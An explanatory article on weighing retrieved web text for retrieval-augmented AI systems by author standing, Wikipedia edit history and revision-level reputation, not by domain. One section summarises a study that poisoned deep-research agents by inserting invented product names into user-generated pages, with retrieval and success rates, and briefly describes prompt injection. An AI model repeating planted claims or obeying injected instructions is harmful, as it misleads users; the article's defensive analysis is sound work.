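# Judging retrieved text by its author, edit history and revision instead of its website

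## Why is the website's name a poor guide to whether its text can be trusted?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents fetched for that question, instead of relying only on its training. Chatbots with web search work this way, as do many assistants that companies and public bodies run over their own files. The answer can only be as good as the documents, so every such system needs a way to decide which ones to believe. A common shortcut is to judge text by its website, giving more weight to a government site than to a forum. This works tolerably well where a publisher takes responsibility for each page, but badly on Wikipedia, Reddit and other sites where almost anyone can add text.

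### How a system answers from fetched text

In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. Its archive holds about 670 relevant articles by experts. Software converts each article and each question into a list of numbers called an embedding, built so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system picks the articles whose embeddings are closest to the question's and pastes them into the prompt of one of Google's Gemini models, which writes an answer and cites them. In a second mode, the model runs its own web searches and cites the pages it finds. RAG in the broad sense covers both modes, though some authors reserve the term for closed collections like the archive.

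Experts flagged at least one cited source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they reviewed (35%), almost always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged archive articles far less often, and only for being out of date, since the archive dates from 2011 to 2013. The archive also left many questions unanswered. A service that must give current answers on many subjects will therefore have to search the open web and sort good sources from bad ones itself.

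### Where domain reputation comes in

Domain reputation is one trust value given to everything a website hosts. Its crudest form is a list of allowed or blocked domains. OpenAI's *Web search*, a documentation page for developers, describes a filter that takes up to 100 allowed domains or up to 100 blocked ones. The sample code, a search about a diabetes drug, allows five medical and government sites and blocks reddit.com, quora.com and wikipedia.org. Anthropic's *Server tools* describes a similar filter, which can target one section of a site in searches but only the whole domain when fetching a page. Software enforces these lists. Asking the model to prefer certain sites has much less effect. In the Icelandic test, a list of trusted domains in the prompt raised their share of citations only from 12% to 21%.

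Other systems turn the domain into a number. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes a filter that keeps only documents whose domain scores at least 0.7 in a published set of ratings, and gives any unlisted domain a zero. The number can also be a ranking prior, a weight that moves a document up or down the results. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, for example, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiply a document's similarity to the question by a reliability value for its source type.

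The scores given to websites can be crude. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a defence against misinformation in retrieved text, assigns 0.90 to any domain with "wiki" in its name, 0.80 to .gov and .edu addresses, 0.50 to .com addresses and 0.20 to domains with "forum" in the name. Reddit is a forum, but reddit.com would get 0.50 like an ordinary commercial site. MIRAGE gives these scores little weight, though, and relies mostly on agreement between sources. Wikipedia gets the top score from MIRAGE but is on one company's sample blocklist, and a developer could defend either choice.

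A third approach derives the value from links. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, March 2026) uses PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search engine, which scores a site highly when other high-scoring sites link to it. The benchmark gives 10,000 domains a PageRank score from 0 to 9 and tests how well language models estimate each domain's authority. The best model's ranking correlated with PageRank at about 0.75, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

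The same work has the best evidence in favour of domain reputation. Yao and colleagues took 120 yes/no questions, mostly the sort that attract misinformation, and gave each one ten web documents from sites of high and low PageRank. A model rated the authority of each document's address without reading the document, and only the top-rated documents were used to answer the question. Accuracy rose for all five models tested. For Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, it rose from 58% to 77% when only the top-rated document was kept. Choosing documents by relevance lowered accuracy for four of the five. The test is small, but it suggests that across the web at large the address is some guide to reliability.

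An appendix to the paper shows the limits of that information. The 34 social media domains in the benchmark have an average PageRank of 6.00, higher than the government domains (5.68) or the educational ones (5.64). Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, scores 6, while the education department of Xinjiang scores 2. The scores are based on links, and people link to social media constantly. Yet Yao and colleagues regard such platforms as low-authority because their users publish without vetting.

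### One value for many writers

On a user-editable site, a paragraph that has stood for ten years and one that a new account added a minute ago have the same address, so even a better formula than PageRank would give them the same score. If the score is high, the system trusts the new paragraph because of what other people wrote. If it is low, the system rejects the old paragraph along with the new one.

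How much this matters depends on how often a system uses such sites, which varies widely between products. Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, collected 3,861 answers about political parties in the United States and Japan and graded each cited domain by how hard it is for an outsider to place content there. Domains with a low barrier supplied at most 0.1% of the citations from OpenAI's GPT-5, but 12.9% (US) and 17.2% (Japan) of those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. That category includes personally owned websites as well as open platforms. *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026), which counts open platforms separately, reports that they supply up to 22.2% of citations on election questions.

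### What happened when researchers planted text

Deep-research agents run many searches and write a long report with citations, so a single bad page is a small part of what they read. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested whether this makes the agents hard to mislead. They ran three open-source agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) on 176 questions in 11 topic groups, such as cancelling a Comcast subscription, choosing antivirus software or finding a restaurant.

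Pages from user-generated platforms made up 17–23% of everything the agents retrieved, and some of these pages came up repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues call a page recurring if an agent retrieves it for at least two different questions in one topic group. STORM retrieved 163 such pages, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40, and each agent retrieved some in at least 10 of the 11 groups. One YouTube video turned up for 11 separate questions. The number of recurring pages varied widely by topic, with STORM retrieving 48 on cancelling Comcast but only one on weight-loss supplements.

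Reddit accounted for more than half of the user-generated pages in every agent's results. Wikipedia has no separate figure because it is grouped with four other platforms, and the five together made up 6–9%. The numbers are therefore mainly evidence about Reddit and may not apply to a wiki, where other editors can delete a bad sentence.

For the attack, the team altered nothing on the live web. They placed software between the agent and the search engine. Whenever a search happened to return a chosen page, the software added a sentence of about 13 words promoting a product or business that does not exist. If no search returned the page, the agent never received the sentence. The overall success rate is therefore a product of two others:

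P(name in report) = P(page retrieved) × P(name in report, given that the page was retrieved)

With one altered page per topic group, the results were:

| Agent | Page retrieved | Name in report, given retrieval | Name in report, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract highlights the middle column's range of 38–51%. The right-hand column is closer to what a user would face, assuming the planted text is still on the page when the search runs. Even when the agents received whole Reddit threads, with planted text making up only 0.5–3.9% of what they retrieved, the invented name appeared in 30–53% of the reports for which the altered page came up. Rates varied by subject, with invented roadside-assistance firms appearing in 45–100% of such reports and invented cryptocurrency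 investments in 0–30%.

Zhang and colleagues found that user-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those in OpenAI Deep Research. They did not attack commercial products, because that would have meant posting false text on real sites.

They also tried blocking eight user-generated platforms, which stopped the attack on Co-STORM and barely lowered its quality score, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The authors doubt that the score reflects what a report loses when first-hand advice is removed, which seems reasonable for questions like how to cancel a subscription. Software that looks for odd wording did poorly. Planted text read more smoothly than ordinary posts, so a filter for clumsy prose would have removed the genuine posts first. If neither the site nor the wording reveals planted text, the remaining evidence is the record of who added it, when,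 and what other people did with it afterwards.

The experiment left out moderation, so it did not test how long planted text stays up or whether a search engine's crawler copies it before moderators remove it. Moderators are already dealing with planted text. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts on peptides and hormone therapy because sellers were posting there to influence chatbots. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that Wikipedia editors have also noticed a flood of promotional text.

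### False claims and planted instructions

Planted text can contain false claims or instructions. The invented restaurants and supplements are false claims, which the model treats as information and repeats. Prompt injection is planted text that the model follows as an instruction, for example to ignore other sources or send a file somewhere. Zhang and colleagues tested only false claims, so their success rates don't measure how often a model would follow a planted instruction.

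The usual remedies for false claims and injected instructions differ. Comparing sources, as MIRAGE does, can expose a false date or a wrong name, but it is less useful for a claim about a business that no other page mentions. It also doesn't protect against an instruction that takes effect as soon as the model reads it. The main precaution against injection is to limit what the model can access. OpenAI, for instance, advises developers to run public web searches and lookups in private records as separate requests, but this doesn't prevent a false claim in the answer. On a wiki, however, adding either kind of text leaves a record in the edit history.

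### What a page's history records

On a wiki, a page is a series of saved versions. Each version is a revision, with its own number, author and time, and the full series is the edit history. A revert is an edit that undoes earlier edits and restores a previous version. Here is the history of an invented article about an invented bridge:

| Revision | Saved | Account | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 4 March 2016 | Marta | Creates the page: "The bridge opened in 1931." |
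| 102 | 19 June 2021 | Devi | Adds the bridge's length |
| 103 | 2 November 2026, 14:05 | Visitor88, one day old | Adds: "The bridge is unsafe. Travellers should book the Corran ferry." |
| 104 | 2 November 2026, 14:31 | Devi | Reverts 103, restoring the text of 102 |

A system that fetches the page at 14:06 gets revision 103, which contains both Marta's ten-year-old sentence, kept by everyone who edited after her, and an advertisement added one minute earlier. The article's address doesn't distinguish the two, but its public edit history does. At 14:32 the system would get Marta's and Devi's text again, and anyone could still inspect revision 103 in the history.

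### Five places to attach trust

A trust value can attach to the domain, the page, the author, the revision or the passage. Each choice separates some things and lumps others together:

| Level | Can separate | Gives one value to |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | This wiki from other websites | Every article and every editor on it |
| Page | A closely watched article from a neglected one | Marta's sentence and the ferry advertisement |
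| Author | Devi from Visitor88 | An account's good edits and its bad ones |
| Revision | 103 from 102 | The old and new sentences inside 103 |
| Passage | Marta's sentence from the advertisement | The words within that passage |

Trust values assigned to authors are useful because they carry over between pages. If Visitor88 planted the ferry in one article, the account's other edits deserve a second look. But these values can also mislead for years. Zhang and colleagues mention the Zhemao hoaxes, in which one editor of Chinese Wikipedia created hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for over a decade. An account like that looks experienced until someone checks its work, and the age of its text would not have raised suspicion either.

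With a value for each revision, a system can skip revision 103 and use 102, which loses no useful information here because 103 added only an advertisement. If the new account had reported a real closure instead, skipping 103 would have sent travellers to a closed bridge. With a value for each passage, the system could keep Marta's sentence and either withhold the new one or mark it as unconfirmed. But to compute passage values, software has to trace every sentence through the history to the account that wrote it, including sentences that later editors moved, trimmed, or deleted and then restored.

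## What do account age, edit count and user rights say about a contributor?

Software can look up the account that saved any Wikipedia revision and read the account's registration date, edit count, user rights and block record. Together these make up the account's standing. They are the easiest author signals to collect because they are public and need no analysis of the text. On average they separate good contributors from bad ones fairly well, but they are weaker evidence about a single sentence. They are weakest for newcomers, who may be experts making a first correction or banned users starting again.

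### Ranks that come with time and edits

Editors get some rights automatically and have to request others, as Wikipedia's page on user access levels explains. English Wikipedia has two automatic ranks above an ordinary account:

| Rank | Account age | Edits | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoconfirmed | 4 days | 10 | Creating articles, renaming pages, uploading files, editing semi-protected pages |
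| Extended confirmed | 30 days | 500 | Editing extended-protected pages as well |

Protected pages are pages where administrators, editors who can block accounts, have restricted editing. Wikipedia's *Why create an account?* lists the permissions. In May 2025 an editor proposed raising the 30-day minimum to 90 days in Wikipedia's request for comment on the extended confirmed definition (2025), but Wikipedia's rough guide to extended confirmed protection still gave 30 days in March 2026.

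An automatic rank adds nothing to account age and edit count, since the software grants it without anyone checking the edits. Requested rights are better evidence because another person has usually looked at the editor's work. Automatic ranks are still useful for judging text on protected pages. While a page has extended protection, nearly every new sentence on it comes from an account with at least 500 edits, though older sentences may date from before the protection.

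Edit count is the easiest part of a contributor's standing to inflate. It goes up by one whether someone corrects a comma, rewrites an article or inserts an advertisement, and an editor who saves one piece of work in ten steps gets ten edits for it. Edits that others later revert can count too. An editor can reach 500 edits in 30 days by making about 17 small corrections a day. Wikipedians jokingly call caring too much about the number "editcountitis". Reputation scores based on how much of someone's work survives are meant to measure quality instead.

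A record of blocks needs careful reading. *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias* (Bayer and Bri, 2026) reproduces the abstract of Ryan McGrady's study of more than 20 million block log entries from 2004 to 2024. Most of the activity is automated blocking of open proxies, servers that anyone can use to hide where a connection comes from. These blocks have grown sharply since 2020 and usually precede any bad edit. Among the other blocks, McGrady found a trend towards longer durations and vaguer reasons such as "disruption". An account blocked for disruption may have planted false text, or may have written accurate text and quarrelled about it.

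### Editing without an account

Wikipedia also lets people edit without registering. Until recently it credited these edits to an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The address was only a rough guide to who was writing, because several people can share one address and one person can use many. Most Wikimedia sites now credit these edits to a temporary account instead.

According to Wikipedia's information page on temporary accounts, when someone edits without logging in, the site stores a cookie in their browser and creates an account with a name like ~2025-82295-62. Later edits from that browser go to the same account, even if the IP address changes. The account expires after 90 days, or sooner if the person clears their cookies. To slow down abuse, the software creates at most six temporary accounts a day from one IP address, at least ten minutes apart.

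For up to 90 days, a temporary account can track a browser better than an IP address did. Later edits appear under a new account, so someone who has corrected chemistry articles for ten years without registering will never appear to have more than 90 days' experience. Administrators and some other trusted editors can see the IP addresses for 90 days after each edit and connect one temporary account to another. A retrieval system that reads only public data can't, so it has less information about these contributors than Wikipedia's patrollers do.

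The rollout of temporary accounts is nearly complete. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, began with small wikis in October 2024, according to *Deployment plan for Temporary Accounts* on Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker. French, German and Japanese Wikipedia followed in June 2025 and English Wikipedia on 4 November 2025. According to Wikipedia, its Russian edition is the only Wikimedia wiki still without them in 2026. In April, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Deploy temporary accounts to Russian Wikipedia* still gave no date for the change.

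Early measurements suggest hiding IP addresses did little harm. Foundation staff compared the 30 days before and after the change on 18 large wikis. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Analyzing the roll-out of temp accounts on major pilots* reports no significant change in how often editors reverted unregistered contributions or in the total number of blocks. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* also found no significant change in edits, registrations or total blocks on English Wikipedia and three other large sites. A month is a short test, and counts of reverts and blocks miss abuse that nobody noticed. Some English Wikipedia editors complained that patrolling had become harder, and the foundation surveyed them about it in April 2026, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Post-TA enwiki Sentiment Survey* records.

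### Do contributors with better standing write better text?

The most useful comparison is historical. In *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?*, Tran, Hill and colleagues (2019) studied 11,363 edits that people made to English Wikipedia between 2007 and 2018 through Tor, a network of volunteer-run relays that hides a user's IP address. Wikipedia blocks Tor, but the block had gaps. These contributors had no visible standing and had gone out of their way to avoid identification.

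For each month, the team drew equal numbers of edits from three other groups: unregistered editors outside Tor, new accounts making their first edit, and accounts with more than one edit. They counted reverts, and four people also judged a sample of about 850 edits from each group without knowing who had written them.

| Contributor | Article edits reverted, 2007–2013 | Edits judged not damaging, 2007–2018 |
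|---|---|---|
| Tor users | 41.1% | 70.1% |
| Other unregistered editors | 30.3% | 72.1% |
| New accounts, first edit | 35.2% | 64.6% |
| Accounts with more than one edit | 5.5% | 92.7% |

The big gap is between the last group and everyone else. Registering an account didn't by itself indicate quality, since first edits from new accounts did slightly worse than edits from people with no account. The last group mixes near-beginners with veterans, so the figures don't show how much experience it takes to reach 92.7%, or whether 500 edits is a sensible threshold.

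The revert column makes Tor users look worse than the judges thought they were, partly because Tor users often reverted other people, and editors undid 71% of those reverts. Of their other edits, 64% survived, almost the same share as for first-time editors. Prejudice may also have contributed. Of the 2,124 reverts of Tor edits that came with an explanation, 162 mentioned something like a proxy, a ban or a missing edit history. If editors revert people partly because they lack standing, revert rates will overstate how well standing predicts quality.

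The judges could not look anything up and passed any edit that gave them no reason for suspicion, so they would probably have counted a fluent false claim about an obscure business as harmless. The study is therefore good evidence about vandalism and clumsy editing, but much weaker evidence about planted text written to look normal. The Tor edits were also only those that got past Wikipedia's block, so they may not represent what Tor users would write without it.

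### Vandals and other new users

Two accounts of the same age can behave very differently. *VEWS* (Kumar, Spezzano and Subrahmanian, 2015) compared 17,027 accounts that administrators had blocked for vandalism with 16,549 other accounts. All had registered between January 2013 and July 2014. The vandals averaged about 9 edits each and the others about 37, but the vandals' count is low partly because the blocks stopped them from editing.

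Both groups usually returned to pages they had already edited, often within minutes. They differed most clearly in discussion. About 65% of the ordinary users made their first edit on a discussion page or similar, compared with 10% of the vandals. Vandals also moved faster, making 70% of their edits to pages that were new to them within 15 minutes of their previous edit, compared with 54% for ordinary users. When vandals returned to a page, someone had reverted their previous edit there in 34% of cases, compared with 5% for ordinary users.

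The VEWS software used such patterns, but no text and no information about reverts, to classify more than 85% of accounts correctly. Half the accounts in that sample were vandals, and the share is likely to be smaller in practice. If 50 of every 1,000 new accounts were vandals and the software was right 85% of the time about both groups, it would flag about 43 vandals and about 143 people who had done nothing wrong.

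VEWS still shows that behaviour can add some information to account age and edit count. It is doubtful that this would help with planted text, because someone promoting a ferry company can take their time and post on a discussion page first. Kumar and colleagues also took their labels from blocks for vandalism, so the software was trained to recognise the people administrators had caught.

### Why newcomers start with so little trust

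If people can open new accounts at will, a system that trusts newcomers more than proven vandals gives vandals a reason to re-register. Suppose it gives new accounts 50 points of trust out of 100 and cuts proven vandals to 10. A vandal can then abandon the account, register another and have 50 again. The penalty works only if new accounts get no more than 10 points, so honest newcomers are also limited to 10.

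In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated how much a community loses when people can easily change pseudonyms. In their model, a large group of players meet in random pairs, round after round, and each can cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 point each, and two cheats earn nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Each player can see everything their partner has done under the partner's current name. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave for good and newcomers replace them.

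Players can easily sustain cooperation when their names are permanent. They follow a rule of cheating anyone who broke the rule in the previous round and cooperating with everyone else, so cheating loses a player more points than it gains. If players can change names freely, one can cheat to earn 2 points instead of the 1 from cooperating, then take a new name, and others will cooperate with them again in the next round.

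To stop this, starting over has to cost at least the one point that cheating gains. Let V be what a player with a good record can expect to earn from the next round onwards, and N what a newcomer can expect. A player has a 1 − α chance of still being there for the next round, so cheating doesn't pay when:

(1 − α) × (V − N) ≥ 1

If everyone treats newcomers as well as established players, V equals N and the condition fails, so players have to treat newcomers worse. In the arrangement that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who cooperate anyway. If a tenth of the players leave each round (α = 0.1), V has to exceed N by about 1.11 points, which requires established players to cheat in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. The group then loses α/(2 − α), or about 5%, of what it would earn under full cooperation.

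Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group where mistakes sometimes happen, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than making newcomers accept worse treatment at first. Trusting newcomers until somebody cheats and then punishing everyone would be kinder, but that rule collapses after one malicious player or one honest mistake.

Wikipedia can treat newcomers more leniently than the model suggests because other editors can undo their bad edits. The site can therefore publish most new edits immediately and correct them later. A retrieval system may fetch the page before the correction, so the argument applies more strongly to retrieval systems than to Wikipedia.

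The 4-day and 30-day thresholds act as an entry fee in time and work, though some of that work improves articles. Such a fee deters some people more than others. Friedman and Resnick show that an entry fee large enough to deter the rich keeps out the poor. Similarly, a company selling supplements has the resources to make 500 edits, or perhaps buy an account that has them, while a pharmacist with one correction to make probably won't bother.

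Their preferred remedy is a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once per community. An intermediary checks the person's identity and certifies the pseudonym, using cryptography that keeps it from learning which pseudonym it certified. This would prevent people from escaping a bad record by taking a new pseudonym, without publishing anyone's real name. But somebody would have to run the identity checks, and some contributors, such as those in countries that punish editing, may not want to take part.

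### From the account to the edit

An account's age, edit count and user rights give a starting estimate of whether its edit is acceptable. By the judges' figures in the Tor study, a system that ignored every first edit from a new account would discard about 65 acceptable edits for every 35 damaging ones. Accepting every edit from accounts with more than one edit would let in about 7 damaging edits per 100.

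Those 7 add up because experienced accounts make so many edits. If they made 80 of every 100 edits and unregistered editors outside Tor made the other 20, each group would contribute about six damaging edits at the study's rates. Ignoring the unregistered editors would remove half the damaging edits, along with about 14 acceptable ones.

The estimate also leaves out most of what matters about a particular claim. A user with 20,000 edits about football may know nothing about drug interactions, and a first-time editor who reports that a bridge is closed may be the engineer who closed it. Standing is therefore more useful for deciding which edits to check, for instance against the source they cite, than for deciding which are true.

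The usefulness of these signals also depends on when the system checks them. An account's edit count and rights at the time of an edit are what a system could have known then, while today's figures can make text from the account's first week look like the work of an experienced editor. But a block in November for inventing sources also casts doubt on the account's edits from March, so a system that stores copies of pages needs to check the block log again after saving the text.

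## How is a contributor's reputation computed from the survival of their edits?

Author reputation, unlike edit count, depends on how much of a contributor's past work later editors have left in place. *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* (Adler and de Alfaro, 2007) describes the best-known way to calculate it, which uses only the saved revisions of each page. The resulting scores predicted which edits would be undone only slightly better than edit count did. The method also gives newcomers and vandals similar scores.

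The system infers reputation from how editors treat each other's text, without asking them for ratings. When Devi edits a page after Marta, the software counts a vote for Marta if Devi leaves Marta's sentence alone and a vote against her if Devi deletes it. If a third editor puts the deleted sentence back, Devi's own reputation suffers. Adler and de Alfaro see this as an advantage over ratings, which people can give to friends and rivals without risking their own reputations. People with several accounts could still manipulate the 2007 version, so Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Pye proposed a more resistant design in *Robust Content-Driven Reputation* (2008).

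### Text survival and edit survival

One of the system's two measures of survival is text survival, the share of the words added by an edit that remain in a later revision. If Marta adds 100 words and 80 of them remain after Devi's edit, text survival is 80%. To calculate it, software has to trace each word to the revision that introduced it.

Text survival misses a lot of useful work, such as putting muddled paragraphs in a sensible order or reverting vandalism, because these edits add no new words. Edit survival covers these cases by measuring how much of a change lasted, whatever kind of change it was. It compares three revisions: the one before the edit, the one just after it, and a later one by somebody else.

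edit longevity = [d(before, later) − d(after, later)] / d(before, after)

Here d is the distance between two revisions, roughly the number of words someone would have to change to turn one into the other. The numerator is how much closer the edit brought the page to its later form, and the denominator is the size of the edit. The result ranges from −1, for an edit that others completely undid, to +1, for one they kept in full.

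The distance itself has a formula. If turning one revision into another takes I inserted words and D deleted words, then:

d = max(I, D) − ½ × min(I, D) + M

M is the amount added for moved text, and it grows with the length of the passage and how far it moves. An inserted or deleted word counts as 1, and a replaced word counts as ½.

Suppose an edit adds 100 words to a page, so d(before, after) is 100. Four things that might happen next give these results:

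| What the next editor does | d(before, later) | d(after, later) | Edit longevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all 100 words | 100 | 0 | +1 |
| Rewrites them at the same length | 100 | 50 | +0.5 |
| Deletes half of them | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Reverts the edit | 0 | 100 | −1 |

The second row shows why a replaced word counts as ½. If it counted as one deletion plus one insertion, d(after, later) would be 200 and the score would be −1, the same as for a revert. A person who wrote a useful first draft would then lose as much reputation as a vandal. Adler, de Alfaro and colleagues (2010) recall in *Reputation Systems for Open Collaboration* that they expected this choice to remain an obscure detail in the code, but Wikipedia contributors repeatedly asked them about it.

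### From one edit to a reputation

The software processes all of the wiki's revisions in chronological order. When one author saves several revisions of a page in a row, the software keeps only the last, so authors can't gain extra reputation by splitting one piece of work into several saves. Each new revision changes the reputations of the people who edited the page shortly before.

The first rule rewards surviving text. It applies to each of the previous ten revisions, unless the same person wrote it:

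gain = 13.08 × 0.6 × (share of added words still present) × (number of words added)^0.6 × log(1 + R)

R is the reputation of the person who saved the new revision. The second rule deals with edit survival, applies to the previous three revisions, and can take points away:

change = 13.08 × 0.4 × q × (size of the edit)^0.6 × log(1 + R)

q = [2.2 × d(before, later) − d(after, later)] / d(before, after), multiplied by 19.09 if it is negative

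The constants look arbitrary because Adler and de Alfaro found them by computer search, choosing the values that made low reputation the best predictor of short-lived edits on Italian Wikipedia. The exponent 0.6 makes a 100-word edit count about four times as much as a 10-word edit, instead of ten times. The 2.2 allows for some deletion, so somebody who adds text loses points only if later editors remove more than about 69% of it. The 19.09 makes contributors lose much more reputation when their work is undone.

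If someone with a reputation of 100 saves the next revision after the 100-word addition, the rules give the author of the addition these points:

| What the next editor does | First rule | Second rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all 100 words | +574 | +842 | +1,416 |
| Rewrites them at the same length | 0 | +651 | +651 |
| Deletes half of them | +287 | +230 | +517 |
| Reverts the edit | 0 | −7,306 | −7,306 |

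One full revert lowers an author's reputation by about as much as five full approvals raise it. But reputation can't fall below zero, so a new author has almost no reputation to lose.

The result also depends heavily on who the next editor is. If a brand-new account made the same revert, the author would lose only 151 points. Without the logarithm, the vote of an author with the highest possible reputation would weigh about 220,000 times as much as a newcomer's, and newcomers' opinions would never matter. The logarithm reduces the ratio to about 105. If everyone had an equal vote, experienced editors might leave vandalism alone to protect their scores, because vandals often revert the people who clean up after them.

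The ten-revision limit stops an article's first contributors from collecting points at every later edit. Adler and de Alfaro found that three revisions were enough to judge edits on a wiki whose contributors did not know about the limit. For a live system, they recommend gradually reducing the weight of the votes, since people could learn to work around a sharp cutoff.

Every contributor starts with a reputation of 0.1. If they started at zero, each vote would have a weight of log(1 + 0), which is zero, and every reputation would stay at zero. If they started with a high reputation, anyone with a bad record could benefit by registering again, as in Friedman and Resnick's model. People who edit without an account stay at 0.1 because the software can't tell them apart. Reputation is capped at 22,026 so that prolific editors can't accumulate so many points that reverts no longer affect them.

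In the bridge article, Visitor88's advertisement is 10 words long. If this is the account's first edit, Visitor88 has a reputation of 0.1 when a retrieval system fetches the page at 14:06, the same as an engineer whose first edit reports a real closure. Devi's revert at 14:31 lowers Visitor88's reputation to zero, but Visitor88 can get the 0.1 back by opening another account.

### How well reputation predicted short-lived edits

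Adler and de Alfaro tested whether an author's reputation at the moment of an edit predicted how well the edit survived. They computed reputation only from revisions before the edit and survival only from revisions after it, so a match between them would not be circular. They used 714,280 revisions of 154,621 Italian articles, up to October 2005, and 4,837,243 revisions of 536,930 French articles, up to July 2006. The French results are the fairer test because they had fitted the constants on the Italian data.

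An edit counted as short-lived if its edit longevity, averaged over up to the next three revisions, was −0.8 or lower, which means later editors had undone nearly all of it. Text longevity is the approximate share of added words that survives each further revision. If it is 0.9, about 35% of the words are left after ten revisions. Text counted as short-lived if its text longevity was 0.2 or lower.

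An author had low reputation if the logarithm of their score fell in the bottom fifth of the scale, or below about 6.4 points out of 22,026 before taking the logarithm. Precision is the share of low-reputation authors' work that was short-lived. Recall is the share of all short-lived work that came from low-reputation authors. Both count words instead of edits, so a long edit matters more than a short one.

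| Wikipedia and authors | Edits: precision | Edits: recall | Text: precision | Text: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, registered only | 23.9% | 32.2% | 5.9% | 37.8% |
| Italian, registered only | 14.2% | 19.4% | 3.9% | 38.7% |
| French, everyone | 48.9% | 82.9% | 19.0% | 90.4% |
| Italian, everyone | 30.6% | 71.3% | 7.6% | 84.1% |

Among registered French authors, 5.7% of all editing was short-lived. Among those with low reputation, the share was 23.9%, about four times as high. Still, more than three-quarters of their editing was not short-lived, and authors whose reputation was not low did two-thirds of the short-lived editing.

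The figures look much better when unregistered people are included, but mostly not because of the reputation rules. Unregistered people have a fixed score of 0.1, so they all count as low-reputation, and they were also the largest source of short-lived work. The higher recall therefore mainly reflects the fact that editors undid much of what unregistered people wrote, which a system could use without calculating any reputations. On French Wikipedia, low-reputation contributors' work was about 4.2 times as likely as average to be short-lived when unregistered people were excluded, but only about 2.4 times as likely when they were included.

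### What volunteers thought of the short-lived edits

An edit can disappear for reasons other than poor quality. To find out how often this happened, Adler and de Alfaro asked seven volunteers to rate 680 revisions of Italian Wikipedia as good, neutral or bad. The sample included high- and low-reputation authors, and short- and long-lived contributions.

Of the short-lived edits by low-reputation authors, the volunteers judged 66% bad and 19% good. Of those by all other authors, they judged 16% bad and 68% good. Good edits can disappear because articles on current events need constant updating, or because editors remove maintenance notices once someone has dealt with the problem. The software also records a paragraph as deleted from an article when someone moves it to another one.

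After correcting for this, Adler and de Alfaro estimated that low-reputation authors made about 49% of the short-lived edits that were actually bad and wrote about 79% of the short-lived text that was actually bad, again leaving out unregistered authors. These estimates are rough, because the sample is small and the volunteers often disagreed, but they suggest that reputation is a better guide to quality than the reverts alone imply. They also show a weakness in the second rule, which lowers an author's reputation when others remove their work, even if the work was good.

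### Is it better than counting edits?

All of this calculation has to improve on edit count, which costs nothing to look up. Adler and de Alfaro ran the same test on registered authors using the number of edits as the reputation:

| Wikipedia | Score | Precision for edits | Recall for edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Author reputation | 23.9% | 32.2% |
| French | Edit count | 21.6% | 28.3% |
| Italian | Author reputation | 14.2% | 19.4% |
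| Italian | Edit count | 11.5% | 19.1% |

The differences are small, and edit count had slightly higher recall for added text on both wikis. One explanation the paper offers is that people whose edits keep getting reverted tend to give up or start again under a new name. They never reach a high edit count, so the count partly reflects whether edits survive.

Adler and de Alfaro regard edit count's good performance as an artefact, because nobody in the data was trying to raise a count that determined how much others trusted them. If edit count did determine trust, they expect people would make many pointless edits, perhaps with automated tools, whereas a score based on survival would encourage lasting work. The argument is reasonable, but the 2007 data can't test its prediction about behaviour. For text written when no retrieval system used either score, edit count would have worked nearly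 as well as survival.

*Measuring Contributions to the Wikipedia* (2008) proposes a related measure, total edit longevity, for questions such as who deserves credit for an article. A vandal's total quickly becomes negative, while the total of someone who has done little stays close to zero. Under the 2007 reputation, both are at the bottom of the scale and can't be told apart.

### Why precision is low

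Precision is low mainly because the low-reputation group contains so many beginners who do good work. An author can leave the group with a single good paragraph. In the example above, one accepted 100-word addition raised its author's score from 0.1 to more than 1,400 points, and the threshold for low reputation is about 6.4. The people in the group have either had nothing accepted yet or recently had something undone, and their scores barely differ. Even those with a bad record make some good edits.

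Reputation should be most useful for text that nobody has checked yet. If a sentence has survived years of editing, its survival is already evidence of quality, and the author's reputation adds little. For a sentence added a minute ago, the author's record is one of the few pieces of evidence available. On Italian Wikipedia, the next revision removed 3.87% of all newly added text, compared with 6.36% of new text by low-reputation authors. The score was therefore informative, but a system that ignored all new text from low-reputation authors would have discarded about 94 words that survived the next revision for every 6 that did not.

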